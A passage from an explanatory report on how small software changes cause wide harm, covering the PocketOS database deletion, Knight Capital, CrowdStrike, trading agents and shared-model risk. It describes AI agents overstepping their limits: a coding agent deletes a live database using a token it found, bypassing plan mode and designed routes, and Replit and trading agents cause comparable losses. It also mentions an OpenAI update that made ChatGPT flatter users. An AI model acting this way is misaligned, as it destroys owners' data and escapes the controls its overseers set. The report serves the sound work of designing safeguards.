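### Which change would have saved the data

Crane points out that the agent deleted the database even though he was paying for the best model on sale and had written explicit safety rules. In a later post, quoted on Hacker News, he added that Cursor was in plan mode, which the company markets as read-only until the user approves. If that is right, a control that should have stopped the command failed, and Crane notes that a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 to a "critical bug" in how the mode was enforced. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have given its account of the incident. ABC News asked both for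 comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Better models will make this mistake less often, but programmers on Hacker News disagreed about how reassuring that is. Some argued that a model can produce any command, so sooner or later one will produce a disastrous one. Others replied that engineers accept risks as small as that of a meteorite strike. I side with the first group here, mainly because nobody could say how small this risk was.

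Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires, which for this token meant permission to change domains. Crane writes that Railway offered no tokens with limited permissions and that every token was "effectively root", able to do everything. Abdelwahab answers that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest type. He concedes that Railway's set-up page did not make the choice obvious.

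Both could be right, because those limits restrict where a token works but apparently not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production, where the database also was, so even the narrowest such token might have been able to delete it. Keeping the token somewhere the agent could not read would have prevented the deletion, at least that day. ServiceNow's advice that an agent should never have more permissions than the person deploying it would not have helped, since Crane was allowed to delete his own database.

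A recent backup, stored separately and out of the token's reach, would have cut the loss from three months to perhaps a day. PocketOS could have arranged this itself, and many Hacker News commenters harshly criticized Crane for blaming two suppliers and not himself. *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault*, written by backup specialists, suggests that PocketOS had never tested a recovery. The criticism is fair, but a backup would not have kept the software running while someone restored it.

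The remaining cause is that the delete call took effect immediately, and I think changing this would have helped the most. Railway already delayed deletion for customers who clicked "delete" on its website. Abdelwahab writes in another post that the software marks the volume and schedules its deletion. The customer gets an email with a link to restore it. The wait was 48 hours, and Crane had noticed the loss within ten minutes. He would have clicked the link, and the rental firms might never have heard about the deletion.

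The delay works regardless of why the agent acted, which token the customer chose or how old the backups are. In the harm formula, it raises the share of the harm that people can undo. A cap on the number of actions, like the one HMRC adopted or the automatic limits used in trading, would not have helped, because the agent did the damage with a single action.

The fix also took little work. Railway had already built the mechanism but had not connected it to an older API call that did the same job. It made the connection within days, and an employee confirmed the change to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway had put its safeguards on the pages that people click through. When Cooper first heard from Crane, he replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals", or tests of AI behaviour, for it. Those tests missed another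 company's agent calling Railway's API directly.

### Keeping the last step away from the agent

Delayed deletion protects the volume but not the data inside a running database, and docrocket-mad lost data to a command that acted inside one. It also works only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane knew immediately because PocketOS's software stopped working. If the volume had instead held old records that staff opened once a month, a deletion on Friday afternoon would have become final on Sunday afternoon, while the office was closed.

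Crane's main demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Adding an "are you sure?" to the API would not achieve this, because the agent would probably have answered yes. It would probably also have made a second call or switched off a protection setting if the API had required that. As one Hacker News commenter put it, "It's a privilege issue, not an execution issue." The approval has to arrive by a route the agent cannot use, such as a prompt on the owner's phone. An emailed link is weaker if the agent can read the owner's email.

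Crane suggested in the same discussion that all destructive actions should require human approval. Another commenter objected that nobody could then automate deletions, and many ordinary scripts routinely create and delete test databases. It seems better to require approval only for live data and rely on the delay elsewhere. American Legal Blogger's *The AI didn't go rogue* (2026) would put the check in Cursor itself, and faults whoever set it up for not requiring approval before destructive commands. Crane would then have seen a line containing "volumeDelete", provided he was reading the requests and not just clicking through them.

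Within days of Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback, and add a planning-only mode, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent confined to a test copy can destroy only that copy. PocketOS also had a staging environment, but a token on the same machine gave access beyond it. A planning mode protects less if it is mostly an instruction to the model, as some programmers suspect Cursor's is.

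Railway now steers agents towards a dedicated connection with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The agent in April bypassed the routes Railway had designed and used a raw command with a token it had found. Any agent on a machine with such a token can still do that, but the deleted volume now survives for 48 hours.

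The delay only helps data stored with a company that offers one. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

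## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of erroneous trades, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The system followed fixed rules and used no AI. It went wrong because a technician had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers.

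Knight's loss built up over millions of trades averaging about 100 shares each, unlike the PocketOS deletion, which took one command. A cap on Knight's positions would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight had set one but had not connected it to anything that would enforce it.

The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

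### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100, and it had to stop sending orders once the exchanges had filled them.

An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter of shares traded to determine when to stop. Knight abandoned Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence to use it for something else, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so for seven years the code remained on the servers with no way to stop once it started.

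In 2012 Knight wrote new router code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router how to treat an order. On an updated server, "yes" meant the new programme, but on a server with the old code it still meant Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed the eighth server. No second person checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but there were none for the router.

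When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg for every flagged order it received and kept trading. Another part of Knight's software registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. Each of the 212 orders produced about 19,000 trades on average. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

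Trading on this scale also moved prices against Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Most of the harm fell on Knight, whereas the CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed computers around the world. The loss left Knight struggling to meet the capital requirements for brokers, and within a year its parent company had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

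Any one of four small steps would have prevented the erroneous trades: using a new flag, removing the old code in 2003, retesting it in 2005, or checking the servers a second time. Like Tymshare's compiler, the Power Peg code became dangerous because other parts of the system changed.

### Ninety-seven emails and a harmful repair

From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. They named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have served as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did read one could have found the wording reassuring.

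Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building on their monitoring screen. The screen had no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged on busy days. The trades were going into an account that held positions from several sources, so their origin was hard to identify.

While the router kept trading, the engineers looked for the fault and uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back is a sensible response to most bad releases, but the previous version contained Power Peg, so more customer orders triggered it.

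Disconnecting the router would have ended the problem at once, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. The decision would have been hard because the router alone carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Whoever switched it off would have stranded customers' orders, relying on a screen that was often wrong. If a limit is set in advance, people don't have to make that decision.

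### The $2 million limit

The erroneous trades accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the combined value of shares the account owned and owed, but had not linked that limit to the software that sent orders.

If the positions grew at an even pace over the 45 minutes, a connected limit would have tripped almost immediately:

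($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Applying that share to smaller positions gives a rough estimate of how much other limits would have saved. The fourth row uses Google's figure of 17 minutes for the length of a typical outage.

| What stops the router | Time taken | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
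|---|---|---|---|
| A $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| A $20 million limit | 8 seconds | $20 million | $1.4 million |
| A $200 million limit | 81 seconds | $200 million | $14 million |
| Engineers, at Google's pace | 17 minutes | $2.5 billion | $175 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The positions probably did not grow at an even pace, because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. But even if they had grown at only a tenth of the average rate at first, they would still have reached the $2 million limit in about eight seconds. The losses in the first three rows are probably too high, since smaller positions move prices less.

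A $2 million limit might have tripped constantly. The account also held legitimate trades waiting for someone to sort them out, and a firm of Knight's size could easily have had more than $2 million of those on a busy day. Staff tend to switch off a safeguard that halts the business every week. A $200 million limit would have avoided most false alarms and still prevented about 97% of the loss, so connecting a limit mattered far more than choosing exactly the right number.

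A position limit needs timely and complete data. Knight's monitoring screen lagged, so a limit that relied on the same figures would have tripped late. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups also ignored orders already sent but not yet filled, which could add up to a lot of money at 1,500 trades a second.

Another useful check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Each trade was small, so no single order looked wrong, but the router sent millions of smaller orders for 212 customer orders, far more than necessary. Software could have detected that excess without any information about Power Peg.

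One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically at a set profit or loss limit. As with Railway's delayed deletion, the safeguard existed but did not cover the route that failed.

### What the market access rule did and did not do

American law already required brokers to have a limit connected to their order systems. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and all of it had been in force for at least eight months by the day of the loss. It covers any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or that lets customers do so through its connection. The rule applies regardless of the amount of software involved, so the broker has to check a customer's orders even if they come from a ten-line script.

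The rule requires automatic controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size, or duplication. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight's compliance staff concluded that its controls satisfied the SEC's market access rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and the written description of the controls left out whole trading desks. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it did comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error and that he believed Knight's controls met the rule.

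In a smaller accident in October 2011, one of Knight's desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in a press release (SEC, 2013) that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

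The SEC's market access rule did not prevent the loss, but it let the SEC punish Knight for lacking a required safeguard without having to show that anyone had meant harm or that the new code was unusually risky. In this first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost, so fear of a similar accident probably gave brokers a stronger reason to improve than the fine did.

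It is hard to tell how much the rule has helped since, because a runaway program that a broker's limit stops after one second causes no disaster to write about. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers under the SEC, describes failures that examiners were still finding thirteen years after Knight's loss. Some firms had no reasonable limits on orders, and some could not show why they had chosen the limits they had. Others left certain types of order out of their checks, as Knight had when it did not apply its price cap to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212. FINRA does not report how many firms had these faults, so its list shows only that the rule has not ended them.

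### AI agents that place orders

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a fortune, at least on paper, while trying to send a small tip. Its maker, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, wrote a first-hand account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, an account on X, and permission to trade. Strangers then created a joke currency in its name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens at a time for people who begged from it online.

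On 22 February the agent's software crashed, and Pash had to start a new session, which wiped its working memory. He told it to read its old conversations. From these it picked up the habit of tipping, but it didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought around $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, assumed it had just bought everything there, and sent it all.

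Estimates of the gift's value differ. The agent's post, quoted by ForkLog, put it at a quarter of a million dollars and the intended tip at $4. Pash puts the gift at about $450,000 and the intended tip at $300, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at about $441,000. SolanaFloor also reports that the recipient got only around $40,000 for them, which is plausible, since few buyers would take a twentieth of a joke currency at full price. Publicity from the mistake then brought in so many trading fees that the wallet ended the day with over $300,000.

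The case is still useful because every payment has an amount that can easily be capped, unlike an action such as deleting a volume. By Pash's figures, the agent sent about 1,500 times the intended amount, and a limit of $1,000 per transfer, enforced by the wallet rather than the model, would have blocked it. Pash's only limit was the $50,000 he put in. When strangers put in more, the amount the agent could send rose to several times what he had chosen, without any action on his part.

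Ordinary investors can now use a similar arrangement. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) lists five companies that introduced AI trading agents for retail customers that year: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five place the risk of a bad trade on the customer. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, so the agent can lose only what the customer has set aside, plus any gains. It also sends a phone notification for each trade, which can help the customer catch a series of mistakes but comes too late to prevent a single large one.

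The market access rule still applies to these brokers, but it does not keep an agent from overspending a customer's money. Suppose a customer puts $20,000 in the account and asks an agent to buy $200 of a stock, and the agent spends the whole $20,000. The customer can pay, the order is an ordinary size for the broker, and it isn't a duplicate, so it wouldn't trigger the broker's controls. The rule protects brokers and markets from orders that could do them serious damage. To prevent the overspending, the customer would need a smaller per-order limit that the agent cannot change.

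Seven House Democrats asked the SEC about trading by AI agents in June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to agents, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* The letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), contains 13 questions, including whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, and who is liable when an agent errs. They asked for answers by 31 July, and the SEC does not appear to have published any.

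FINRA has said more, though mostly as advice. In its December 2025 report, it warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and suggested that firms consider where to put a human check and how to restrict what agents can do. In January, it was asking firms how they were handling the technology, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

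By December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, and its advice had become more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the suggested safeguards, including detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. A broker that followed this advice would keep its own agents away from the trading system, but several brokers now invite their customers to connect agents that trade.

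## One fault in many places: the CrowdStrike update and shared AI models

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty file to computers running its software. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on several continents the same day. The incident is the closest documented case to a small change causing mass harm worldwide.

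No AI made a decision in the CrowdStrike incident. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the faulty file as a set of pattern-matching rules, separate from the machine learning models that the company also puts on its customers' computers.

### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. The company releases new versions of it and, between releases, sends out small files of rules, which it calls content, to change what the program looks for.

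Version 7.11, released in February 2024, could look for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's specification let each rule for finding these attacks test 21 pieces of information about a message, but the integration code supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepted any value, so the program never had to look one up.

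On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, and one of them required the sensor to check the 21st value. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Because that part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

The update instructed the sensor to check a 21st input that the sensor's own code, which customers had been running since the spring, did not supply. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) gives a shorter version, in which the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. That wrongly suggests the file carried an extra piece of data.

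CrowdStrike had tested this code, but its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the 21st value, so none could trigger the fault. The feature passed a stress test in March, and four earlier rules worked in live use. On the day of the update, an automated validator checked the new rules against the specification, which listed 21 values, and passed them. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the problem, because the crash came with the next message checked against the rule.

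### Stages for code, all at once for content

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages. Its own staff ran them first, then customers who had volunteered, then everybody else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the rule files went to all customers at once, and customers could not control when they arrived.

The company's reason was speed, since a new attack technique can spread within hours. It also correctly regarded a rule file as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", but that data determined what a program in the kernel did.

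This case fits better than most so far with the suspicion that safety attention follows engineering effort. The program took years to build and got manual testing, Microsoft certification and a gradual release, while the rule file, which an engineer could create by filling in fields on a screen, got an automated check. CrowdStrike did give rule files some safety attention by building a validator for them, but it trusted the validator too much.

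The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 Coordinated Universal Time, and crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. If the crashes came at an even pace, a response within the 17 minutes that Google plans for would still have left about 1.9 million machines down. A first stage limited to 1% of the affected machines would have crashed 85,000, and CrowdStrike would have noticed quickly because a crashed computer stops reporting in. Waiting ten minutes before the next stage would have reduced customers' protection very little.

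Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. The sensor loads early in the start-up of Windows, so many of them crashed at every restart until somebody removed the file by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. The outage caused 7,000 canceled flights at Delta, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

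The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft attributed the scale of the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run critical services. The number of affected machines is therefore a poor guide to a fault's reach unless one also knows what depends on them. The outage was catastrophic by the wider definition, though at the mild end, since most of the harm was delay and almost every machine recovered.

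### Repairs and lawsuits

CrowdStrike fixed the fault within weeks. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading from it. The company also now releases new rules to a small test group first and then to successively wider groups, pausing each time to look for problems, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Microsoft has since begun requiring the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and it is building a way for their software to work outside the kernel.

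Most of the lawsuits have failed. Shareholders claimed that CrowdStrike had concealed its poor testing and had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case because the shareholders had not plausibly alleged false statements or an intent to defraud, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. They did not appeal before the deadline, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. In May 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026).

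Delta's lawsuit is the main one still open against CrowdStrike. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike sent out the update "without staged deployments" (quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*) and that testing it on one computer would have caught the error. In May 2025 a Georgia judge held that these allegations, if true, could amount to gross negligence (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*). No court has yet decided whether they are true. The two companies were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) filed its accounts for the quarter that ended in April.

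Those accounts and the preceding annual report put the company's legal and other expenses from the incident at $196 million after insurance. That is under 4% of the losses Parametrix estimated for large American companies, although it excludes the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep its customers. Some victims have recovered money from elsewhere. United's cyber insurer argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

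### Ten lenders and one model

CrowdStrike's customers shared the same software. Similarly, most organisations that build thin wrappers call one of a few companies' models. If a model misjudges a certain kind of case, every organisation that relies on it may misjudge that case in the same way. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets one disease destroy the whole harvest.

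Suppose a million people with good credit each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes a million wrongful rejections in total. How the lenders reach their decisions affects who receives those rejections, but not the total. In the middle row of the table, half of each lender's mistakes come from a fault all ten share, and the other half are independent.

| How the lenders err | Rejected by at least one lender | Rejected by all ten |
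|---|---|---|
| Independently | 651,000 | Almost certainly nobody |
| Half of mistakes shared | 447,000 | 50,000 |
| All using the same model | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With independent lenders, two thirds of the applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but all of them can get a loan somewhere. With one shared model, far fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are can't borrow from anyone. The shared model is worse if the tenth rejection does much more harm than the first, which seems true for someone who needs a car to get to work. In practice, the middle row is the main worry, because lenders that look different can still shut out 50,000 people. Auditing one lender would not reveal this, since each has the same 10% error rate in all three rows.

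The economic argument comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models two firms hiring in turn from the same pool. When each firm forms its own judgement, the second brings a fresh opinion. If both use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second firm takes the ranking's next choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can do worse overall when both adopt the algorithm, even without bad luck or a sudden shock. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement and each firm gains by adopting it.

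### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies ought to help, but less so if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, with more answers to choose from, the models agreed on 42% of their joint mistakes, against 13% by chance.

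In the first set, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. Based on their regression, the researchers estimated that two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. A team that picks the best model from each of two rival companies may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects. The same problem affects a platform that uses one model to check another's decision on an appeal. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those weaker than itself, partly because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

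More accurate models still make fewer shared mistakes. If two models are both wrong on 10% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, they share a mistake in 6% of all cases. If they are both wrong on only 3% and give the same wrong answer in 74% of those, they share a mistake in about 2%. The remaining mistakes are harder to catch by asking another model, because the two models agree on a larger share of them.

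The researchers then simulated firms hiring for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked their quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates for any firm, so the rejections may not all have been unfair. The results partly reversed when the simulation let firms make offers until they had filled their posts. Applicants who were hired got employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. Firms did best with the latest models, even though those were more alike than a random selection of models.

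Multiple-choice tests and CVs are very different from the decisions in a real wrapper. Models can also make the same mistake because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, which would lead independent people to agree too. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues report that a parallel study by Goel and others also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why newer models would have reversed this trend.

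### From shared mistakes to a shared failure

Correlated errors continually leave some people rejected by every lender. For hospitals and airlines to stop on the same morning, there must also be a common trigger, such as a change to the model. Companies that sell models usually let programmers stay on a fixed version for a while, much as CrowdStrike let its customers stay a version behind, but many products use the latest version.

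One documented bad model update had much milder effects. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company says it had run its usual evaluations and tried the update on a small share of users, who liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

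Staged release works well against crashes because a crashed computer is easy to detect. A model that has become slightly too agreeable, or slightly too ready to answer "yes" to a question about fraud, is harder to detect because it keeps running and returns answers in the right format. If 500 marketplaces had connected such a model to their payment systems, each would see a small rise in frozen payouts. The model's supplier would have the best view of the pattern, but would not know which "yes" answers were wrong. This scenario is hypothetical, and no public record shows an update to a language model causing harmful actions across many organisations at once.

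### Power grids and markets

Simple faults in electricity grids have caused mass harm before, without AI. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise that they were losing power lines. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

Identical settings in many places can also disturb a power grid. In July 2024 a fault on a line in Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centres in the area were set to switch to their own backup power after several dips in a short time. That setting was sensible for each data centre, but together they took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid within moments. Operators had to cut generation to compensate, and nobody lost power.

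A utility is unlikely to give a ten-line script control of its power lines. Control rooms restrict what can connect to them, security rules apply, and American operators must run the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any one line or power station. Customers' equipment is less protected. A company managing home chargers could use one API to cut off 260,000 electric cars charging at 7 kilowatts each. That is about 1,800 megawatts, the largest single loss that the British grid plans for. British rules address part of this danger by making home chargers wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they respond to a signal. Like CrowdStrike's new staged updates, the delay makes it unlikely that everything fails at the same moment.

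On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts on the future level of share prices. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to a joint report by two American regulators, fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the index regained most of its loss within minutes. Some researchers and the exchange dispute how much the program was to blame, but the safeguard worked regardless of the cause.

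Regulators have since added more automatic pauses, and brokers must have the kind of limits that Knight had not connected. Official warnings about AI in finance are mostly about what could happen. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that trading models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. That October, the Financial Stability Board, a group of regulators from the largest economies, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how much firms depended on a few AI suppliers.

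The best reason for doubt is that British financial firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous in a 2024 Bank of England survey. But since then, several American brokers have invited customers to connect trading agents. If many of those agents used the same few models and read the same alarming headline, they might sell together. Nobody knows whether they would control enough money to move a market.

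### Nuclear command

On 3 June 1980, an early warning system falsely showed Soviet missiles approaching on screens at American command posts, first a few and then hundreds. A 46-cent computer chip had failed and was putting wrong digits into messages that should have shown zero. Bomber crews started their engines, then stood down after officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

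In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time their countries had said so together. The statement is short and non-binding, does not define human control or provide a means of verification, and does not include Russia. It fits what American commanders say they want. The general in charge of US nuclear forces said in 2024 that AI should help sort information faster but must not make the decision.

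A trivial integration is therefore very unlikely to have the power to launch a missile, and no documented case comes close. Launch systems are isolated from ordinary networks, several people must act together, and both governments have political reasons to keep these safeguards.

It is easier to imagine a small integration, such as a tool that summarises intelligence reports for busy people. The 2024 statement covers only the decision, not the information behind it. Approval procedures could miss such a tool for the same reason that hospitals missed CrowdStrike's rule file. The hospitals had already approved the security software, and the file arrived through it without anyone there making a further choice. In 1980 the officers could compare the screens with the sensors. If a model had summarised both sources, the same mistake could have appeared in each, and the check would have been much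 less useful.

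## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No documented failure of a small integration has come close to involving a weapon. The eight cases below range from one deleted database to 8.5 million crashed computers. No AI made any decision in four of them: the British and Australian benefit schemes, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike.

| Case | Size of the change | Connected to | Actions before it stopped | How the fault came to light | What people could undo | Was an AI model's error a cause? |
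|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants, 2025 | One prompt, used on 1,162 descriptions | Officials who could send letters in the agency's name | More than 1,400 grants cancelled, most in one day | Grantees knew at once; ChatGPT's role emerged from court-ordered documents | A court voided the cancellations after 13 months; lost research time is gone | In part |
| Child Benefit, 2025 | One check moved, a longer travel search, a longer letter | Benefit payments | 23,794 families suspended between August and October | Claimants' calls, journalists, MPs | The payments, often weeks late | No AI |
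| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | One averaging rule, with staff checks removed | Debt collection and tax refunds | Debts against more than 400,000 people in four years | Complaints within months; a court case ended it | The money, but not the distress | No AI |
| Meta account bans, 2025–2026 | The link from a model's score to a ban | Facebook and Instagram accounts | Unknown; Meta restored about 5.5 million EU accounts in six months | Appeals, complaints, journalists | Many accounts, but not lost income | Probably, in many cases |
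| Instagram recovery, 2026 | One missing comparison of two email addresses | Password resets | Up to 20,225 accounts in 44 days | Meta found it the day word began to spread on Telegram | Access to the accounts, but not privacy | Not according to Meta |
| PocketOS, 2026 | One API call | The live database and its backups | One | The software stopped working | Apparently all the data, after two days | Yes |
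| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code left on one of eight servers | Stock exchanges | More than 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Staff saw the positions growing | Little of the loss | No AI |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One file of rules | The core of Windows | About 8.5 million crashes from a file available for 78 minutes | Computers crashed | Nearly all the machines, many by hand | No AI decision |

Meta's bans fit least well, because only the link is small and the system around it took enormous effort to build.

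### Borrowed power

In all eight cases, the change got its power from an existing system, such as a payment system or a trading router. A few lines of code can hardly do great harm any other way, and harmless code, such as a script that sorts email, also relies on existing systems. A more useful question is whether the change had more power than its job required.

In four cases, the access or power used was broader than it should have been. PocketOS's token for managing web domains could also delete storage, Instagram's recovery tool could send a reset link to any address, and DOGE and the Australian government did things the law did not allow. But HMRC has to be able to suspend a benefit, Meta has to be able to close accounts, and Knight's router existed to send orders in bulk. CrowdStrike is arguable, because Microsoft is now trying to move security software out of the core of Windows.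 The usual advice to grant as few permissions as possible therefore deals with about half of these cases. The others needed a limit on the amount of harm or a better check on each action.

None of the eight systems seems to have had a working automatic limit on the number of actions, though Knight had chosen a figure for one. A limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single action did the damage. It probably would not have helped much at the NEH either, because officials there wanted a large number of actions. A cap on all of Meta's bans would mostly protect spammers, so it would have to apply only to established accounts. In the other five cases, a simple cap would clearly have helped, provided somebody looked at the results before raising it.

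### Who was hurt, and for how long

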